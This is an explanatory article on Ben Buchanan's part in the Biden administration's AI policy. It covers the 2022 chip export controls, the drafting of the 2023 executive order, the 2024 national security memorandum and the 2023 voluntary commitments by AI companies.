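# Ben Buchanan and the drafting of the 2023 executive order and the 2024 national security memorandum on AI

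## Ben Buchanan, his office and the two documents

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI) who worked in the White House under President Joe Biden from 2021 to January 2025. From June 2023 he was special adviser for AI, a staff post in the office of the White House chief of staff. While he held that post, Biden signed two wide-ranging directives on AI. Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (the order) gave agencies across the federal government work to do on AI, in areas from health care to public safety. National Security Memorandum 25 of October 24, 2024 (the memorandum) covered the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the protection of the American companies that develop it.

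Descriptions of Buchanan's role range from leading AI policy to helping coordinate it. Penguin Random House's author page, *Ben Buchanan*, says he "led the development and execution of AI policy" with the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign, defence and intelligence policy. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, uses weaker terms. Its page *Ben Buchanan* describes him as "responsible for coordinating" the administration's actions on AI, and its notice for a talk, *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* (2026), says he "helped coordinate" them. The subjects of such pages usually supply or approve the wording, so the choice of verb is weak evidence of how large his role was. Contemporary accounts also credit Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff; Arati Prabhakar, the president's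 science adviser; former president Barack Obama; and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

### Career

Buchanan took his undergraduate and master's degrees at Georgetown University in Washington. He then went to King's College London on a Marshall Scholarship, a British government award for American graduates, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. There he earned a doctorate in war studies. He had not planned on an academic career, and in an interview with McGee (2018), *The Intersection of New Technology and International Security*, he said there was no chance he would have done a doctorate without the scholarship. He had studied Arabic for three years and thought of specialising in the Middle East. An internship in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) during his master's degree turned him towards technology, and he went on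 to work with the New York City Police Department on new tools for counterterrorism.

Buchanan did his doctorate under Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, and his first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, grew out of his research on how states hack one another. He held a postdoctoral fellowship in the Cyber Security Project of Harvard's Belfer Center, according to the Wilson Center's *Ben Buchanan*, and began teaching at Georgetown in autumn 2018. He also directed the CyberAI Project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the university's think tank on technology and security. By then AI had become his main interest. He had already written about it for policymakers while at Harvard, and at CSET he argued that computing power mattered more than data in the competition between states.

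Buchanan went to work at the White House in 2021, on leave from Georgetown. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, had joined the administration that March and hired him under a law that lets agencies borrow university staff. His titles in the early years overlap. The author's note reproduced by Abbey's for *The New Fire*, his book with Andrew Imbrie, calls him an assistant director of OSTP, while later biographies list him as director for technology and national security on the NSC. The Cipher Brief's interview *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation* introduces him as both an adviser to OSTP and special adviser for AI.

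The dates of the last post are more certain. Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) dates it from June 2023 to January 2025. The Berkman Klein notice gives a start date of 2021, which would make Buchanan special adviser during work that he did under other titles or that other people led. Alexander Macgillivray left the White House as Buchanan moved up, resigning on June 8, 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Artificial Intelligence Aide Departs White House Tech Team* (2023). Macgillivray had helped write the administration's proposal for an AI Bill of Rights and in effect ran the White House technology team. Buchanan now teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

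### What a special adviser can and cannot do

The president appoints White House staff without a Senate vote, and no statute gives a special adviser for AI any power of his own. He cannot issue a regulation, spend a department's budget or give orders to a cabinet secretary. Those powers belong to the president and the heads of departments. For example, when Biden wanted safety-test results from AI developers, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had the authority to demand them.

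Buchanan himself described several of the gaps in a June 2024 talk to the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for officials and AI specialists. He said the government could not make companies tell the public what data they had trained their models on, or require them to watermark AI-generated content. Copyright was awkward too, because the Copyright Office belongs to the legislative branch.

His influence inside the administration also had limits, even at its height, and some important decisions about AI did not involve him. In a public conversation that December, he discussed the new export controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, but said he had not worked on them. He also could not comment on reports of chip smuggling, because the chief of staff's office stays out of investigations into particular companies. The conversation is transcribed in *International AI Policy*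 (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

An adviser like Buchanan has a place in the interagency process, the rounds of meetings and written comments in which departments agree on a text before the president signs it. White House staff call the meetings, circulate the draft and decide how to answer the comments. When two departments want different wording, staff look for a compromise. If they fail, the dispute goes to more senior officials and ultimately to the president. Controlling the draft gives staff considerable influence, although every department can object to the text.

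Buchanan says he had to learn the practical side of working in government. In an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled making a point in a meeting and being told that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the others were dealing with practice. He said that over four years he learned whom to call, how to run a meeting and how to build a coalition of agencies, and he named Tarun Chhabra, a colleague on the NSC staff, as the model. He attributed his promotions to being good at explaining things. He said others knew more about AI, but he knew enough to explain it briefly to Biden, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who had many other issues to handle.

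Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had more control once he worked with the chief of staff's office and on domestic policy, and that the administration hired probably more than a thousand people for AI work across the agencies in 2023 and 2024. At CSIS he gave an example of how the office worked. In September 2024 the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, joined Sullivan and the director of the National Economic Council in convening the heads of AI companies, chip firms, data-centre builders and electric utilities to find out what was holding up construction. The White House then pressed agencies to process permits faster. Zients needed no new legal power for this, because officials move faster when they know the chief of staff is watching.

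Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). He was replying to a story about his ties to a donor-funded think tank, so he had reason to put it strongly. His statement is consistent with the formal position of his post, but it does not establish whose ideas he brought to the work.

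### Executive orders and national security memoranda

An executive order is a signed directive from the president to federal agencies. It binds them as law does if it rests on a power the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order in the Federal Register, excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission from its definition of "agency". A president cannot command private companies through an executive order alone, so to compel reports from AI developers Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

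A national security memorandum has much the same legal force but a narrower audience, the departments and agencies concerned with national security. Biden addressed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The White House chief of staff was among them, and the memorandum assigned his office to coordinate faster permits for data centres and the power supplies they need. Buchanan was thus helping to carry out an instruction he had worked on. At CSIS he called it a task "we gave to ourselves", then added that the president had given it.

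The other practical difference is secrecy. The government publishes executive orders in the Federal Register, its public daily journal, but a president may keep a national security memorandum wholly or partly secret. Biden published the main text of this one and attached a classified annex on sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Outsiders therefore have only part of the document from which to judge the memorandum or any one person's influence on it.

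Both kinds of directive stay in force after the president who signed them leaves office, but a successor can revoke or replace either with a signature. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Revocation does not by itself cancel what agencies have already done under an order, so Trump told his advisers, in another order printed in the Federal Register (2025), to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's. One of those advisers held the new title of special adviser for AI and crypto, the kind of staff post that a president can reshape as easily as he can fill it.

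### The two texts

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Biden stated that its purpose was to gain the benefits of AI while reducing its risks. He listed eight principles for agencies to follow, covering the safety and security of AI systems, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The order then gives instructions to particular agencies, many with deadlines. Buchanan said at CSIS that it touched on health care, hiring, housing and public safety, with some national security "but not a ton". Most national security matters were left to the memorandum, which the order required.

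The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Biden gave it three objectives: to keep the United States ahead in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to build international rules for the technology. The opening pages rest on the claim that AI had shifted towards large, general-purpose systems, mostly because of private companies. Buchanan contrasted this with nuclear weapons, space flight and the early internet, which the government had funded and so understood from the inside. Officials now had to learn how to adopt a technology they had not invented or funded.

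The two texts differ in emphasis, which has led some readers to think different people wrote them. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at CSIS, reported one panellist's view that a different administration might have written the memorandum. Buchanan replied that the same people had written the administration's AI documents and that the documents were consistent. He thought any apparent tension came from a mistaken belief that care slows a technology down, and he cited the railways, where safety standards had allowed trains to run faster. He did not list the drafters of either document, though "the same people" fits a team better than a single author.

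### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems typically did one job, such as recognising objects in photographs. As the technology improves, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 may not be a year later. The executive order has a separate legal term, "dual-use foundation model", for a large general-purpose model that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety.

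Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a 6 followed by 24 zeros. Developers can estimate that figure before training begins, so a government can use it to decide which models deserve attention. Training also requires specialised chips that few companies can make, so a government can slow a rival through export controls, which are licensing rules for sales abroad.

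### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Buchanan joins the White House staff. |
| October 2022 | OSTP publishes its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. On October 7 the Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| May 2023 | Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris bring the heads of AI companies to the White House to discuss voluntary safety commitments. |
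| June 2023 | Buchanan becomes special adviser for AI. |
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies announce their voluntary commitments. |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the order. The G7 countries release a code of conduct for AI developers the same day. |
| November 2023 | Biden and President Xi Jinping of China discuss AI at a meeting in California. |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials, Buchanan among them, hold talks on AI in Geneva. |
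| July 26, 2024 | The deadline towards which Buchanan and his colleagues were working on the memorandum. |
| October 24, 2024 | Biden signs the memorandum. |
| January 14, 2025 | Biden signs Executive Order 14141, on building AI infrastructure. |
| January 20, 2025 | Biden's term ends, and Trump revokes the order. |

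## Computing power, China and the 2022 chip controls

In 2020, before he joined the White House, Buchanan wrote about AI and China, arguing that progress in AI depended above all on computing power and that the United States and its allies controlled most of the technology for making advanced chips. He had come to this view fairly recently, having given more attention to data in 2017. The export controls of October 7, 2022 were the first major policy to apply that argument, a year before Biden signed the executive order.

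### From data to computing power

In *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (2017), written for officials with no technical training, Buchanan and Taylor Miller described machine learning as software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written. For instance, a filter that blocks emails with the subject "cheap imported drugs" misses "discounted imported drugs", while a program that has learned from labelled emails weighs many subtler signs.

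They stressed the importance of data to the accuracy of such programs, citing a 2001 experiment in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill found that the amount of training data affected accuracy more than the choice of method. They treated computing power mainly as a precondition, since many techniques needed more of it than people outside government could get until recently. In two of their seven recommendations, they asked governments to encourage data sharing and to hire people who would publish and use public data. None of the seven concerned chip sales abroad.

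Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the turning point came between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out scaling laws, the regularities in how a model's errors shrink as its developers add computing power, data and parameters. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, some of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic, described mathematically what had been an intuition. In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model that writes text. Buchanan took it as further evidence that heavy spending on training would produce more capable systems.

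Buchanan set out a framework that year in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. He summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data, algorithms and computing power make up the triad, and he used GPT-3 to show how they combine. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They devised an algorithm with about 175 billion parameters to predict the next word in a sentence, then ran it on powerful computers for days while it adjusted those parameters. Buchanan acknowledged that computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, but he used the division as a guide to national security policy.

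In the Foreign Affairs article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan went further and ranked data, algorithms and computing power. He wrote that policymakers already paid great attention to data and algorithms, and that China did well in both. Its government collected huge amounts of data, and its companies had made notable progress with algorithms. Policymakers neglected computing power and treated it as a boring commodity, but he thought it "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

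Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie kept the three-part division in *The New Fire*, published in 2022, when Buchanan was already in government. In the book, they also discussed whether AI would favour democracies or autocracies.

### Why chips give a government leverage

The full article, which Al Majalla republished under the same title, begins with the demand for computing power. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law, under which the power of a leading chip doubles about every two years, accounts for only an eightfold increase over six years. Developers got the rest by running many chips at once and using chips designed for machine learning. Staying near the frontier therefore required a growing supply of advanced chips.

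The supply of chips depended on very few places. American companies dominated the market for chip-design software. The leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China imported 84 per cent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced there.

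A newcomer to chipmaking could not catch up quickly, even with a lot of money. A new chip factory could cost more than $20 billion, and some of its machines cost more than $100 million each. China's planners had tried to build a competitive chip industry in 1977 and expected to succeed within several years, but decades later Chinese chips still trailed. In 2014 the government tried again with a national investment fund, which aimed to meet 80 per cent of the country's demand by 2030.

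Computing power is the easiest part of the triad for a government to control. Data and algorithms can cross a border as files, and China already had plenty of both. Advanced chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories that depend on tools from three countries. A government that can require a licence for the chips or the tools can limit how much computing power a rival acquires, even if it knows nothing about the rival's algorithms.

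Buchanan warned that controls on chips might bring diminishing returns, because Chinese manufacturers could grow faster without Western competitors. He thought limits on chipmaking equipment were more promising, because China was less likely to be able to develop the equipment on its own. He also wanted the United States to strengthen its own chip industry and give academic researchers affordable access to computing power.

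Buchanan's article gave a wider strategic reason for controlling equipment, an idea that was not his own. He noted that in 2018 the first Trump administration had successfully pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of a $150 million chipmaking machine to China.

### Sullivan's speech of September 2022

Jake Sullivan announced the change of policy on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the controls, at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. In his prepared text (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

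The difference affects how a control works over time. If the aim is to stay two generations ahead, the government can allow sales of older chips each time American firms release a better one, and the buyer's technology improves at the same pace. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the government has reason to keep the limit fixed while American chips improve, so the gap grows with each new generation.

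Sullivan drew a second lesson from Russia. He said allied restrictions after the invasion of Ukraine had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's battlefield capabilities over time, as well as prevent particular sales.

Protecting technology was one of four parts of Sullivan's strategy, along with investing in research and industry, recruiting scientists and engineers, and working more closely with allies. Tarun Chhabra went through the same four parts on September 30 at a discussion transcribed by Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank. Gregory Allen later called Sullivan's address the "small yard, high fence" speech. The phrase, which means strict protection for a small number of technologies, does not appear in the prepared text.

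### What the controls restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the controls as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule restricts China's access to advanced chips and supercomputer components. It also restricts the equipment, parts and American expertise that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips themselves. Buchanan had discussed both options in 2020 and had doubts about the controls on chips.

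Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, explained the technical limits at a public briefing. Her *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) includes these limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) also includes the ones for factories.

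| Target | Limit |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, together with a connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second |
| Supercomputers in China | 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, within a set physical volume |
| Factories for logic chips, which do calculations | Three-dimensional transistors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or more advanced |
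| Factories for DRAM, a computer's working memory | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| Factories for NAND flash, used for storage | 128 layers or more |

The two limits for chips reflect how developers train large models. By Buchanan's figures, training GPT-3 took 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a full day, or about 3 × 10²³ calculations in all. A single chip at the limit, running constantly at full speed, would take about 33 years to do that many. A thousand of them would take 12 days, but only if they could exchange results fast enough to work as one machine, so the speed of the connection matters nearly as much as the speed of the chip.

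The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon avoided it by offering Chinese customers a version with a slower connection. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the 2023 version used performance density, a chip's performance relative to its size, and that he wished the administration had chosen that measure in 2022.

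Commerce also used a foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American software, technology or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan could therefore need an American licence. Commerce applied a similar rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special restrictions. American citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved were not American.

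The bureau set a "presumption of denial" for most applications, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a good reason to grant it. Factories in China that belong to American or allied companies get a case-by-case review. The equipment controls took effect on October 7, the limits on American personnel on October 12 and the chip controls on October 21. Commerce invited comments only after issuing the rule, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions.

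### The official justification

The bureau justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. It said China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms. It said China was also using AI to speed up military decisions, plan logistics, guide autonomous systems, jam radar and monitor its own citizens. Four of the 28 organisations were on the Entity List because American officials believed that supercomputers linked to them had helped with work on nuclear explosives.

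Earlier controls had generally depended on whether an exporter knew that a product would go to a forbidden military use. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research, made this hard to know. A company might sell a chip to a civilian laboratory and be unable to tell whether the armed forces would benefit. Commerce responded by controlling exports of the most capable products to any buyer in China.

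Kendler linked the rule to Sullivan's speech, repeating his phrase about the largest possible lead and saying the new measures were meant to achieve it. She gave AI as the clearest example of the security concerns. But when asked how Commerce had defined AI, she replied that the controls depended on a chip's technical properties and used no definition of AI.

### Japan and the Netherlands

The United States acted alone at first. Commerce said it had briefed and consulted close allies, but other governments had not agreed to matching controls when the rule took effect. Some of the tools on the American list came only from American companies. Chinese factories could buy others from Dutch or Japanese suppliers, so controlling those would cost American firms sales without slowing China much.

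Both countries restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools in 2023. Buchanan told CSIS that critics should judge the policy by this joint result as well as the first American step. He said he could take no personal credit for it and left the subject of equipment to other experts, although in 2020 he had thought equipment was the most promising part of the supply chain.

Exports of chipmaking equipment to China continued despite the agreement with allies. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, told Buchanan that they had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan said the more aggressive option would have been to apply the foreign direct product rule to all chipmaking equipment instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier than the administration did, in December 2024.

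### Who designed the controls

Accounts of the controls usually credit several people. At CSIS, Buchanan said that he, Chhabra and Chris McGuire belonged to a group that had been thinking about computing power and competition with China. He told ChinaTalk that the group also included Saif Khan and Teddy Collins, and that the process began in 2021, when this small group arrived at the White House. The news site Semafor has called Buchanan one of the key architects of the controls.

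Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *WIRED* report that traces the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. The article is less reliable on the contents of the policy, because it says the October 2022 controls restricted model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. Commerce did not list model weights among its nine measures, and the government first controlled weights in the January 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports.

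Some of these relationships were older than CSET. Buchanan and Miller thanked Chhabra and Collins for comments on a draft of their 2017 paper. The group had been reading one another's work for years, so it is hard to say which member first had a given idea. Buchanan's article is good evidence that he held the central idea before he took office, but not that his colleagues learned it from him.

A larger group turned the idea into policy. Commerce wrote the regulation under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and had to work out the technical limits, the exceptions and the effect on supply chains. Other departments argued over it in the interagency process. Buchanan said Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" while Covid-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most senior officials. He also credited Sullivan and Biden with listening to "a bunch of tech folks" and then making the decision.

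Buchanan did not get everything he wanted. He told ChinaTalk that his view had always been "maximalist", although he was more hesitant about chip controls in his 2020 article than that word suggests. Sullivan had to weigh other interests, and Buchanan accepted that a decision to cut off a country of China's size from an important technology should face serious scrutiny. He said he had no part in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and credited Chhabra and Khan for work on it. His willingness to credit others makes his claim to a share in the controls somewhat more believable.

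### Whether frontier models drove the decision

In December 2024, Allen told Buchanan that the official reasons for a regulation need not be the only ones. He accepted that China was using American chips in military programmes, but noted that the law requires the government to give only enough reasons to support its authority. He then asked whether officials in 2022 had already expected larger, general-purpose models and had wanted to act before they arrived.

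Buchanan spoke only for himself, saying he had not discussed the question with the others. His belief that AI and computing power were important was on record before he entered government. He added that the military facts in the official justification were indisputable and "kind of all you need". Some officials may therefore have supported the controls because of frontier models and others because of nuclear weapons, without ever having to agree on a reason.

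The technical limits offer a little more evidence of the drafters' concerns. The limit for supercomputers is measured in operations on 64-bit numbers, which simulations of nuclear explosions and missile flight generally need. AI developers can train models with less precise 16-bit numbers, and Kendler gave the limit for chips in 16-bit operations and described those chips as useful for advanced computing and AI. The drafters clearly had AI training in mind, but the limits would look much the same whether they were worried about surveillance software or a future general-purpose model.

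The controls were in force before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they could not have been a reaction to it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that in 2021 he held several hypotheses that he thought sound "but couldn't prove to anyone". He expected AI to affect cyber operations and competition with China, and models to keep improving as developers used more computing power. The scaling research and GPT-3 made those expectations reasonable, but did not prove that the trend would continue for another five years or that the results would matter to a military.

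This uncertainty helps explain why the group relied on arguments that did not require a forecast. Buchanan said the controls made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The administration could point to existing uses of powerful chips in nuclear weapons and codebreaking, so officials who thought the predictions about AI far-fetched could still support the rule.

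Allen thought the allies would have understood the controls more easily if Commerce had justified them less narrowly and explained how central computing power is to AI, as Biden later did in the memorandum. Buchanan doubted that anyone looked to "dense regulatory documents" for such explanations. He thought allied governments had probably paid more attention to Sullivan's speech.

### The main objection and the reply

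Critics argue that the controls offer a temporary advantage and give China a strong reason to end it. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes the concern that broad restrictions speed up Chinese self-reliance and weaken American companies without measurably improving security. Buchanan raised an early version of this objection in 2020, when he warned about helping China build its own industry. China has also retaliated with licensing rules for rare earths and other critical minerals that foreign manufacturers need.

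Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers can get around the controls by finding algorithms that need less computing power, and that a grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies that police it. It recommends additional controls, such as checks on who uses frontier models through cloud services. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the controls concerned enforcement, because the Bureau of Industry and Security was chronically short of money. He did not think this justified abandoning the policy and wanted the bureau to be better funded.

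Supporters of the controls reply that the American lead in chips is large and growing. David Feith, a former official in the Trump administration, made this case in testimony in June 2026. In *AI American Dream*, he said China's best AI chips were much less capable than American ones and were falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. If he is right, China's effort to build a domestic chip industry has not yet made up for what it lost.

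A lead in chips does not guarantee an equal lead in models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that China has enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 processors, despite a large overall disadvantage. A country can concentrate its supply on one project and still have far fewer chips for everything else. The paper also projects that a single frontier model will need millions of processors by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make it harder to offset a shortage by concentrating supply.

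Buchanan defends the controls by arguing that the lead in computing power "buys us time". In his view, the United States gets no credit for that time if its military and intelligence agencies fail to adopt the technology. He compares this to the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany used better early in the Second World War.

The controls were still in dispute in 2026. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists several bills that would extend them, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, but notes that questions remain about how well such controls work in the long term.

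## Who drafted the 2023 executive order

The executive order of October 2023 involved many more people than the 2022 chip controls, which a small group of officials worked out while most of their superiors were busy with other crises. Biden followed the order closely, the chief of staff's office ran the process, and economic, scientific, legal and national security staff took part. Senior officials had started work on AI before Buchanan became special adviser in June 2023. Colleagues, journalists and later employers have also credited Bruce Reed, Arati Prabhakar, Barack Obama and Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser who went on to run the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

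### Biden sees ChatGPT

Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, showed Biden ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), she recalled that they asked the chatbot about a fairly obscure legal case Biden knew. They then had it explain the case to a first grader and write a legal brief and a song. Biden wanted to know how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were.

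Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, date the demonstration to April, which fits TIME's statement that it came six months before the order. A White House official told them that Biden also saw AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, Commander, and deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of himself. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that Biden could not tell a deepfake of himself from the real thing and found the experience "catalyzing".

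Biden also discussed AI that month with his council of science advisers, which Prabhakar co-chaired. Ambrose (2023) reported for the American Institute of Physics that the council met him privately on April 4 to talk about AI's opportunities and risks. In brief public remarks beforehand, Biden pointed to OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Prabhakar therefore probably helped draw the president's attention to AI, but neither meeting is evidence that her office wrote the order.

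### The May meeting with company chiefs

On May 4, Vice President Harris and nine other senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (Boak, 2023).

The White House (2023) list of participants gives an idea of how many offices had an interest in AI. Zients and Reed came from the chief of staff's office and Sullivan from the NSC. Lael Brainard ran the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy, and Susan Rice was Biden's domestic policy adviser. The others were Prabhakar, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the White House counsel and Mike Donilon, a senior adviser to Biden. Buchanan was not among them, but the staff who attended all held the top White House rank of assistant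 to the president. He could have helped prepare the meeting without being senior enough to attend.

The officials and executives discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to test those systems and how to secure them against attack. In July the companies grouped their commitments under trust, safety and security, which closely match those subjects. The White House said in a July fact sheet, copied in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that it had hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request.

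### The chief of staff's office takes charge

By June 20, Zients's office was preparing a set of federal actions on AI, and top officials were meeting two or three times a week to discuss them, in addition to the agencies' daily work, Boak reported. It is unusual for top officials to meet that often about a single area of policy. Such frequent meetings let staff take a dispute between departments to someone who can settle it within days.

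Buchanan joined this office the same month. He may already have worked on the subject at the NSC, but the senior officials had set the pace and general direction before he arrived. Reed, as deputy chief of staff for policy, had a much wider job, which included the State of the Union address, so an adviser who could spend all his time on AI would have been useful to him.

On June 20, Biden met eight experts from universities and advocacy groups at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. They included Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology; Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group; and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. Prabhakar sat beside the president. The day before, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had hosted a fundraiser for Biden's re-election campaign. In July, Vice President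 Kamala Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On July 21, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of commitments on AI. The text, White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight of them. The companies promised to:

- test their models by red-teaming, in which people try to make a system behave dangerously, using both their own staff and outsiders
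- work towards sharing information about risks and attempts to get around safeguards, with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees, and limit access to staff who need it
- offer rewards or run contests for outsiders who find weaknesses in their systems
- develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models, including the results of safety tests
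- give priority to research on bias, discrimination, privacy and other risks to society
- develop AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

In the red-teaming commitment, companies agreed to give significant attention to whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or control physical equipment. They also agreed to examine whether models could copy themselves and whether models were biased or discriminatory. The list covered concerns of both people who worry most about future models and people who worry most about present harms.

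The commitments were narrower than the announcement suggested. The White House fact sheet, which AGORA reproduces, said the companies would test "their AI systems before their release". But where the full text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than anything then on the market. The companies had therefore made no new promise to test GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan or the image generator DALL-E 2, which marked the existing frontier. The watermarking commitment covered sound and images but not text, and excluded obviously artificial material, such as the default voices of AI assistants.

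The companies faced no penalty for breaking a commitment, and no one was responsible for checking compliance. They intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said managing AI would take new laws and oversight.

Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments on September 12. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action and mentioned the executive order the administration was preparing. Apple joined the following summer, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

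Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that after the May meeting "we then worked with" the companies on the commitments, but he did not say who negotiated for the government. At most seven weeks passed between his appointment as special adviser and the announcement, while the White House also consulted 20 other countries. In his new post, he would have had time to help finish the negotiations but little time to start them.

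### What followed from the commitments

In June 2024, Buchanan spoke favourably of the first year. He said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a long report on their tests when they released Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. Such reports, sometimes called model cards, had been "a big idea that came out of civil society". The companies did not send them to the White House first, because they had made their promises to the public as well as to the president.

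His interviewer, Tammy Haddad, doubted that many people would read the reports, since hardly anyone reads privacy settings. Buchanan agreed about privacy settings but thought the AI reports had received more attention. He said anyone could now read them and hold the companies to their word. He also thought the companies had made substantial progress on labelling AI-generated content.

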